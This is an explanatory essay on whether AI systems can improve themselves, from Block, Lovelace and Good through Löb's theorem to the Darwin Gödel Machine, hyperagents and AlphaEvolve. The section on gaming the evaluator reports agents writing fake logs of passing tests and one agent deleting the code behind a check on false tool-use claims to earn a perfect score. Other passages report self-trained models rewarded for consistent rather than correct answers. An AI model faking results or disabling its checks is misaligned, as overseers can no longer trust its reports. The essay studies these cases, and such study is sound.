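Understanding depends on more than behavior. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up stored answers. A huge team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line of that one.

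The machine's replies are all sensible, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they don't show that he can play chess.

Nobody could build the full table. If there are roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 ways. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic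 behavior, not its internal processes.

If Block is right, how a system produces its answers matters, but that is a separate question from where the system came from. Block noted that the stored conversations could in principle arise by chance, without programmers, and the machine would still only be looking up answers. He also argued that if people built general methods of learning and solving problems into a machine, the resulting intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to its designers, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child.

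The trained and typed models produce their answers in the same way, so this argument gives no reason to treat them differently. Neither can be a complete lookup table. Even Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes hold only about 10^13 bits, far too few to store an answer for each of 10^1,500 conversations. A model that can reply sensibly to most of them must be calculating its answers, although it may have memorized some. Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires, so calculation alone doesn't prove that a model is intelligent.

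His machine is a better warning about some of the simpler systems that people and AI models have written. When a program only looks up facts in a written table, most of the credit for its answers belongs to whoever wrote the table. But if a written network solved problems its author had never considered, the fact that someone wrote it would be a poor reason to deny that it understood those problems.

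## Can a system design something smarter than itself?

In notes published in 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can only do what we know how to order it to do. A machine that solved problems its author had never considered would contradict her claim. But if she was right, it's hard to see how an AI could design a successor better than anything people know how to design.

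Lovelace knew that such orders could still achieve a great deal. Her best-known program calculates a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers. The same 25 operation cards are enough however far the engine goes along the sequence, and nobody has to know the results in advance. She also discussed tables of the moon's motion in which three astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Only 101 of these agreed exactly, and she expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation. So people can order a machine to do something they can't reliably do themselves.

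Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He thought she had falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned a 16-digit number for any 16-digit number it was given, and he defied anyone to predict its answers from those it had already given. But surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, since dice rolls are surprising too. A machine surpasses its designer only if its output is better by some standard, such as winning at chess.

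The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* that a machine could do so through random variation and selection. The machine tries different ways of playing and keeps the ones that win. Its designer has to be able to recognize a win but doesn't have to know which moves lead to one. The machine learns that from experience, so its skill comes partly from the designer and partly from the games it plays.

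Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, extended this to problems in general. A long enough random sequence contains every answer, so the hard part is selecting the right one, but a small selection can set off a much larger one. In his example, someone who knows of two plumbers makes a one-bit selection by choosing between them. A secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log2(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can choose a test, and a machine can use it to select from a set far too large for the designer to search. A weakness of the example is that somebody had to compile the directory.

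Random search can also take far too long. If a design has a thousand settings with a hundred options each, there are 10^2,000 combinations. But if the machine can test each setting separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take just over a day at one per second. Ashby thought many real problems are closer to the easy case, partly because small changes usually have small effects. Gradient descent depends on the same fact. AlphaZero has since answered his original question by learning from its own games to play better than anyone who worked on it.

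### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described two ideas that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over millions of years their descendants have become more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another one apparently has to contain a full description of it and the equipment to follow that description, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

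Von Neumann resolved this by designing a machine that could build a copy of itself from a supply of simple parts such as switches, girders and artificial muscles. It has four components:

- A constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- A copier duplicates any description.
- A controller runs the constructor and the copier, then puts the new description into the new machine.
- A description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller.

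The new machine has all four components, so it can do the same again. The constructor follows the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. Cells use DNA in both ways too. If the description also covers an additional device, the offspring will have it as well. A random change to that part of the description will be passed on, so these machines could evolve.

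Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if there were one or two dozen types of part. But he had no precise measure of what he called "complication", which he described as the potential to do things. His argument shows that what a machine builds doesn't have to be simpler than the machine itself. In evolution, survival determines which changes are kept, but his argument doesn't explain how a machine could tell which changes are improvements.

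Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a similar threshold applies to language models. They suggest that the threshold is introspection, the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and use the results to decide what to change. They show that such programs can exist by using the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They judge that current models have this ability only partially, if at all.

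Introspection would probably make self-improvement more efficient, but evolution improved organisms for billions of years without it. A model could also help train a better one by running experiments, without knowing what its own weights do. Zhang and colleagues present introspection as a possible requirement for complete, autonomous self-improvement, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

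### Good's argument and its weak premise

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that one smarter machine would lead to many more. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He expected the first one to contain a huge artificial neural network, and declined to guess how later ones would work because ultraintelligent machines would design them. His argument has four steps:

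1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design, including itself.
4. The next machine can do the same, and so on, which leads to an "intelligence explosion".

Good called the first such machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper note in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* that people often leave out this condition.

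In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. He measures intelligence by behavior, so Searle's doubts about machine understanding don't affect the argument.

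The step from AI+ to AI++ is the weakest. It assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 100 generations the latest is 1.1^100 ≈ 13,800 times as intelligent as the original, if such a scale makes sense. But if the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%, even though every machine designs a successor smarter than itself, forever. So a system could design something smarter than itself without causing an explosion.

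Extra intelligence may not bring a proportionate gain in design skill, because designing AI systems takes experiments and computer chips as well as clever ideas. A machine could also be superhuman at writing code but only average at choosing what to investigate. Good compared his machine with any one person, but large companies design the leading AI models. A machine would have to outperform such a company and its tools, although it could run many copies of itself to help.

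Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, considers it an open problem how much smarter a mind gets from a given investment in its own intelligence. Logic alone can't determine this, so researchers have to estimate it from how AI development goes.

### Can a program produce more information than it contains?

Another objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. Suppose that a program p runs alone, with no input and no source of random numbers, and prints a successor q. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity:

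K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

If a program p prints a successor q, the shortest description of q is at most a constant c longer than the shortest description of p. This is because you can describe q by giving the shortest description of p and adding "run this and take what it prints", and c is the length of that extra instruction. So the successor can't be much more complex than its maker.

More generations barely help. If p prints an endless list of successors, you can specify the one at position t by giving p and the number t:

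K(successor t) ≤ K(p) + K(t) + c

Writing down a number up to a billion takes about 30 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. A billion generations of isolated self-improvement would therefore add fewer than 50 bits of complexity.

The inequality is correct, but it limits the length of a system's description, not what the system can do. A record of coin tosses can be far more complex than a program that plays perfect chess, and AlphaZero became much more skilled through training with almost no increase in complexity.

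A tiny program can print every possible program up to a trillion bits long, including every AI system that fits in that space. The list is useless by itself, because pointing to the right entry usually takes about as many bits as writing the entry out. But if there were a short test that only a very capable system could pass, a short program could print the first entry that passes it. A simple program could therefore in principle produce an extremely capable one. In practice, the search would take far too long, as it does for AIXItl.

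Together with Legg's theorem, the inequality does mean that a program running alone can't write a predictor much more universal than its own complexity allows. But doing physics or running a company doesn't require a universal predictor.

Real AI systems don't run alone either. If the program also reads some data d, the limit becomes:

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c

The data could be books, experimental results or corrections from users. One terabyte can raise the limit by up to 8 × 10^12 bits. Random noise raises it just as much, which is why the objection doesn't apply to Ashby's machine with its random source. But the noise is useless until something selects from it, so a good test matters more than having enough information.

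### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed the strictest possible test in 2003. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. It works as follows:

1. The designers give the machine a starting program and a goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible over its remaining lifetime.
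2. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, how long each operation takes and what they know about its environment.
3. While the starting program deals with the environment, another part of the machine searches through possible proofs.
4. The search is for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the current program and continuing to search.
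5. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

Suppose the machine often sorts lists of 1,000 numbers by repeatedly picking out the smallest number left. This takes 499,500 comparisons per list. Merge sort, which sorts smaller lists and combines them, never needs more than 8,977. Both methods always produce the same sorted list. The machine could therefore prove that it should switch, as long as it expects to sort enough lists for the switch to save more time than it takes.

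In step 4, "continuing to search" includes any better change that the machine might find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, if the axioms are correct. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the same kind of proof covers every level of self-improvement. The machine therefore needs no separate method for improving the part that makes improvements.

Few useful changes to a modern AI system have proofs like this. No one can prove that a model with new weights will write better software for real customers, because no one has axioms for what customers will want. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no method can determine for every possible change whether it would help. A Gödel machine ignores changes it can't prove beneficial, which is safe but could mean that it never changes. Practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine,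 use tests instead of proofs.

### Löb's theorem and certainty about a successor

Proof runs into a further difficulty when a system wants to replace its own reasoning. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in some logic T, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The obvious way to show that the successor is safe is:

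1. The successor takes an action only if T can prove that the action is safe.
2. If T can prove that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The original AI relies on step 2 whenever it acts, but it can't prove step 2 in T because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a logic capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. So T can prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. The AI would have to work through all its successor's possible actions in advance, which would defeat much of the purpose of building a more capable successor.

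The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P is true". The proof assumes that the logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

Anyone with a proof of S could turn it into a proof of P by adding the fact that S is provable. This reasoning can be formalized in the logic, so the logic can prove "if S is provable, then P is provable". Together with the assumption, this gives "if S is provable, then P is true". That sentence is S, so the logic has proved S. It can then prove that S is provable, and therefore prove P.

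Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI systems in 2013. A successor with a stronger logic doesn't help, because T can't prove that a stronger logic is reliable either. T may be able to prove that a weaker logic is reliable, but then every generation would have to reason with a weaker logic than its maker, much as in von Neumann's example of machine tools.

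Researchers have suggested several ways around this. One is to start with a tall stack of logics, each adding the assumption that the one below it is reliable. An AI that uses the 100th logic can approve a successor that uses the 99th, and so on down the stack, but an AI that uses the bottom logic can't approve a successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found versions in which the stack never runs out, but these had technical drawbacks.

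Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Over time it comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable, without the contradiction that Löb's theorem would cause for a system that required proof. The method is much too slow for practical use. A third possibility is for the successor to send a proof with every action for the original AI to check, but the original AI would then have to keep up.

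Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to be certain about its successor, but it doesn't prevent the system from building a better one. People can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable, yet they teach students who surpass them. A company that picks its next model by testing doesn't need the kind of proof that the theorem rules out. But a test covers only some situations, so a successor could pass and still behave badly in others. The theorem matters most to people who want a guarantee that an AI's goals will stay the same through any number of rewrites.

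### Checking an answer and finding one

Tests can improve a system because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1, which are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. You could check the multiplication by hand in an hour, but Cole reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. A completed Sudoku, a formal proof and a program that has to pass a set of tests are also easier to check than to produce.

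A model can use this gap to learn from its own output. Suppose that it solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. If it makes 64 independent attempts at one of these problems, the chance of at least one correct answer is:

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%

After training on the answers that a checker accepts, the model might succeed 20% of the time and could then solve some harder problems. This is Ashby's combination of variation and selection, with a trained model instead of random noise as the source of variation. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already help improve their successors by creating or selecting better training data.

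Ashby also worked out that a checker that can only accept or reject an answer conveys the most information when both verdicts are equally likely. A model that is right half the time gets one bit from each verdict, while one that is right 5% of the time gets about 0.29 bits on average. A model that is always right or always wrong gets nothing. To keep learning this way, a system therefore needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

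Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter more on hard problems. Suppose that a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. But if the model is right only 5% of the time, the share is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the training examples would then be wrong in ways the checker missed. A checker that works well for today's model may be much less useful for teaching it something new.

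Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing it. For example, checking someone's answer about what year a small bridge opened takes the same knowledge as giving your own. Other answers can be checked only by waiting. A government may not find out for ten years whether an economic policy worked, and even then people may disagree about what caused the result.

### Training without an outside signal

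When no checker is available, developers can have the model grade itself. Zhang and colleagues review the early attempts. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers, but the gains leveled off after a few rounds. In a 2024 study, models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. Models have since become much better at catching their own mistakes, but largely because developers trained them on problems with automatic checks.

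A model can still improve for a while by grading its own answers. In 2025 Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much better models were at judging answers than at producing them. When models trained on answers they had selected themselves, they stopped improving after a few rounds. They improved little or not at all on factual questions, where judging an answer was no easier than producing one.

Another method has a model answer each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. This works if the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, because the right answer will usually be the most common one. But if it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, training will strengthen the mistake. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tested this kind of training on math problems in 2025. At first it worked about as well as training with the real answers. Later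 the models learned to earn the reward by giving consistent answers instead of correct ones, and their accuracy collapsed.

Training on unfiltered output causes a different problem, known as model collapse. Imagine a very simple language model that only copies how often each word appears in its training text. One rare word makes up a thousandth of the text. The model writes 1,000 words, and these become the only training text for the next model. The chance that the rare word is missing is:

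0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

If each model learns word frequencies only from text generated by the previous model, a word missing from that text gets a probability of zero, and no later model will use it. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a less than one in 20,000 chance of being missing from a 10,000-word sample. But its frequency will drift up and down over many generations, and it will probably disappear eventually. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this also happens in real language models. Unusual content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

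Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Zhang and colleagues report that another 2024 study found even a tiny proportion of generated data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models didn't collapse if developers kept the original data and added the generated data to it. In the simple example, the rare word can always come back if the original text stays in the collection.

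Developers have used a lot of generated data since then, and the leading models have continued to improve. So collapse looks like a result of careless training rather than a fundamental barrier to self-improvement. AlphaZero avoided it, although it trained only on its own games, because the rules of chess determined who had won. The largest gains from self-training have also come in subjects like math and programming, where answers can be checked independently of the model.

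An AI that designs its successor can quickly check some of its work, such as whether a new training program runs and whether it is faster than the old one. It is much harder to tell whether a new idea produces a more capable model, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and the only sure test is to train the large model.

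## What happens when a program rewrites its own code?

Testing a change to a scaffold takes much less time and computing power than testing a change to how a large model is trained. The model's weights stay fixed, so an agent can edit its own scaffold, run the new version on a set of tasks and compare the scores within hours. Most experiments with self-rewriting programs now work this way.

Programs that rewrite their own code are older than language models. Before Cyc, Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program whose problem-solving rules were pieces of code that it could modify and test. Ren, Chen and colleagues note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

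In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early example of a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts the model for better versions of some other program and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. A new improver counted as better if the programs it worked on got higher scores. The language model and the test tasks stayed fixed. With GPT-4, the improvers got better over a few rounds, and some reinvented known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, they got worse on average.

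### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a practical version of the Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could edit its own scaffold, but the model, the tests and the rules for choosing which agents to build on stayed fixed.

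The evaluator was a coding benchmark. One set of experiments used SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and another used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
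3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Always picking the highest scorer could lead to a dead end, so the system also favors agents with few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a later system with a very similar rule:

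weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + children)

Here m is the average score of the three best agents, and an agent's chance of being the next parent is proportional to its weight. If m is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.62 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12. An agent that scores 0.40 and has no children gets a weight of 0.38 × 1 = 0.38, so the system is about three times as likely to pick it.

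After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The full benchmark is a fairer measure because the best of 80 agents on a small set of tasks probably owes part of its score to luck. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees.

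The changes were sensible engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view a few lines and replace a short piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

These gains look less dramatic next to what people had already done with the same model. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified set, using a simple scaffold with a similar pair of tools. So the DGM started with a scaffold that held the model back, and it caught up with competent human engineers without their help. Better models have since scored much higher. In September 2025 Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with only two tools.

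Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent did all the editing, even after its descendants improved. This version made progress in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full system could recover from such edits. Two ancestors of its best agent on SWE-bench had scored lower than their own parents.

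The new scaffold also worked with models it had not been developed for. It raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Some of the features the agents found were therefore useful beyond the test they were developed on.

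### Gaming the evaluator

A program that keeps whatever raises its score may find ways to raise it without doing the job. Lenat saw this in EURISKO, which gave each rule a value based partly on the discoveries it had helped to make. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible value because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

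The DGM produced a similar case. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not, for example by writing a fake log that showed their code passing tests. Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to fix this. They added special markers to the record of every real tool call, and an automatic check compared the agent's claims with the markers. Although its instructions said not to change the markers, one agent removed the code that wrote them. It got a perfect score because the check could no longer detect false claims. The researchers discovered this by reading the code, which was possible because the archive kept every change.

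A program can game its score without any intention to cheat. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. That mistake is easy to notice, but an error that raised the score from 50% to 55% would look like progress, and every later version would inherit it.

The usual protection is to put the evaluator where the agent can't edit it and to measure the final result on tasks the agent has never seen. This prevents the agent from rewriting its own test, but it doesn't help if the test leaves out something important. It also means people still decide what counts as an improvement.

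### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM treats a high coding score as a sign that an agent will produce good descendants. In October 2025 Wenyi Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology reported that the score is often a poor predictor. Some high-scoring agents had weak descendants, while some mediocre agents had successful ones.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants have done on the benchmark. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. The agents can edit their own scaffolds, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the model, tests and selection rule stay fixed.

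On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the DGM in the same setup, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in processor time was clearer, at 517 hours instead of 1,231. On Polyglot, it used 347 hours instead of 2,385 and also scored slightly higher. Better selection reduced the processor time needed for the search, but the researchers, not the agents, improved the selection rule.

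### Hyperagents

The DGM's agents also couldn't edit part of its method for making changes. People had written the instructions each agent followed to study its logs and propose a feature, and those instructions were about coding. This matters less when the task is coding, because an agent that gets better at the task also gets better at editing itself. But an agent that gets better at reviewing research papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing code.

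Jenny Zhang, who co-led the DGM work, removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* with a partly new team. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and the other, the improver, edits the whole program, including itself. The first improver's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the parent-selection rule stayed fixed.

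In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM. The researchers then ran them for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot, which is the formula that scores its movements. The table gives the median score over five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen:

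| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with its first improver frozen | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full version clearly beat the one with a frozen improver, but its lead over the hand-adapted DGM could be chance. The gains are also exaggerated, because the starting agent scored zero on paper decisions just because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

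The improvers made some changes that would be familiar to any research team, such as adding code to record each generation's scores and a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one run, the improver recorded in memory that generation 55 was too harsh on papers and that generation 64 was better balanced. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and the improver noted that an earlier change had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria.

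The most informative experiment moved the improvers to a new subject, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots, froze their improvers and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good math grader. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The median results were:

- With the original improver and the original task part, the best grader scored no higher than the starting one, at 0.
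- With only the task part transferred, the gain was 0.10.
- With only the improver transferred, the gain was 0.62.
- With both parts transferred, the gain was 0.63.

Almost all the benefit came from the improver, which had learned something about making improvements that was useful in a new subject. DGM agents developed with hand-adapted instructions showed no such benefit.

Two details weaken the result. The starting math grader scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gap may reflect which improvers got past this obstacle. The researchers also counted rounds, not compute, and a developed improver may use more model calls in each round.

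To test whether the advantage grows, they also ran both the original and the transferred hyperagents for 200 rounds on math grading, this time with improvers that could keep editing themselves. The transferred ones reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. So the earlier experience helped at the start, but it didn't clearly produce a lasting lead.

The researchers estimate that a 100-round run on papers and robots uses about 84 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers think this may be because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the parent-selection rule, starting from random choice. The agents reinvented some well-known methods and averaged 0.491 on the two jobs, compared with 0.428 for random choice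 and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to write optimizers, programs that search for the best solution to a problem. One agent edits the optimizer, while another edits the instructions for both agents. In 100 rounds, starting from a deliberately simple optimizer, the system produced versions that beat leading human designs on three kinds of problem. However, a comparison with human designs can't show how much the self-editing contributed.

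### Editing what trains a model

None of these systems changes a model's weights, so the fixed model limits them all. Other systems edit the code or data used to train a model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, came closest to a self-improvement loop in a real product. It searches through programs that Gemini models write and revise. One task was to speed up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that does a basic operation on a chip, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve could change only the rule for dividing the tables into blocks, and the evaluator measured the running time. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and Google DeepMind said it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

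The difference between those two figures is easy to explain. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a saving of 1% overall means that it had accounted for only about 5% of training time:

0.05 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01

Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped train its own successors slightly faster. But its developers described the gains as moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

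Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a much smaller loop that anyone can run. A coding agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. The data and the scoring code stay fixed. Karpathy ran this loop on *nanochat*, his small chatbot project. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a larger model.

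*What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* reports that an agent cut the time needed to train a model about as capable as GPT-2 from just over two hours to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, then to 1 hour 39 minutes over the next five. Karpathy had already spent months tuning the training code by hand, so any further gain is impressive. But the agent was no better at research after the week, because nothing it changed became part of the agent.

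According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a system called A-Evolve-Training had the job of improving a language model with 30 billion weights. It tested different training techniques over four rounds and used the results to change how it approached later experiments. It raised the model's benchmark scores modestly.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. This fairly describes what complete independence would take, but a system could contribute a lot to its successor without meeting all those conditions.

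*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents can improve other models. Three agents each worked on three small models with 3 to 7 billion weights. For each model, an agent had five rounds to find and select training data that would improve it in math, science, medicine, finance and coding at the same time. The agent could also adjust a few training settings, but the rest of the training program stayed fixed. After each round, the agent saw the model's results on one set of tests, but the final scores came from different questions.

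The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points in the round that looked best on its own tests, but by only about 1 point after the last round. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the agent kept going after its best-looking round. Gains in one subject also came with losses in another. Claude Code raised one model's coding score from 65.0% to 71.9%, but the model's math score fell from 65.3% to 61.0%. Changing only the agent's scaffold, with the same model inside it, moved the gain from 0.2 to 4.3 points.

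### Why the gains shrink

Progress slowed in most of these experiments. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a quality score starts at 0.2 and can't go above 1. Future gains can total at most 0.8, so at most 80 rounds can add 0.01 each. If the system keeps improving forever, the gains have to shrink toward zero.

The argument applies to any score with a maximum, including benchmark percentages. A curve that flattens near 100% may therefore reflect the test's limits more than the system's. But the DGM and the hyperagents leveled off well below 100%, so something else must have held them back, and the fixed model is an obvious candidate.

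Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A better workshop lets the same hands do more but doesn't make them more skillful. They assume that every fixed model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. An agent that rewrites its scaffold may still become able to do new tasks below that ceiling. For example, it might write a script that tests one part of a program separately, then use it to check repairs that it could not check before.

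This affects how safety rules should work. AI companies mostly retest a model after further training, so they might not retest an agent whose scaffold has improved a great deal but whose weights are the same.

Their own measurements are of ordinary revision, not of agents that rewrite their scaffolds. Two Claude models each had up to four attempts to fix each of 55 real software problems. For the stronger model, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 on the second attempt, 0.068 on the third and 0.029 on the fourth. But the agent stopped working on a problem once it had solved it, so the later attempts were at the harder problems, and the averages included solved problems that could not improve.

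They also looked at 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI. Each saved version usually changed less code than the one before, but a similar decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may come from editing in general rather than from AI.

Using more agents doesn't remove the ceiling. A system that takes the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best agent's ceiling in the long run, though it may get there sooner. A majority vote can beat the best agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In tests, 30 agents built on the two Claude models tended to fail on the same problems. On 23 of the 55 problems, more than half of the agents failed.

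Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. It would give one fixed model four scaffolds in turn: no tools, then tools for running tests, then tools for searching code, and finally the ability to write new tools and keep them. If each step let the model solve problems it could not solve before in any number of tries, the scaffold would be expanding what the model can do. If the model solved the same problems sooner, the scaffold would only be saving time.

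### Getting better at improving

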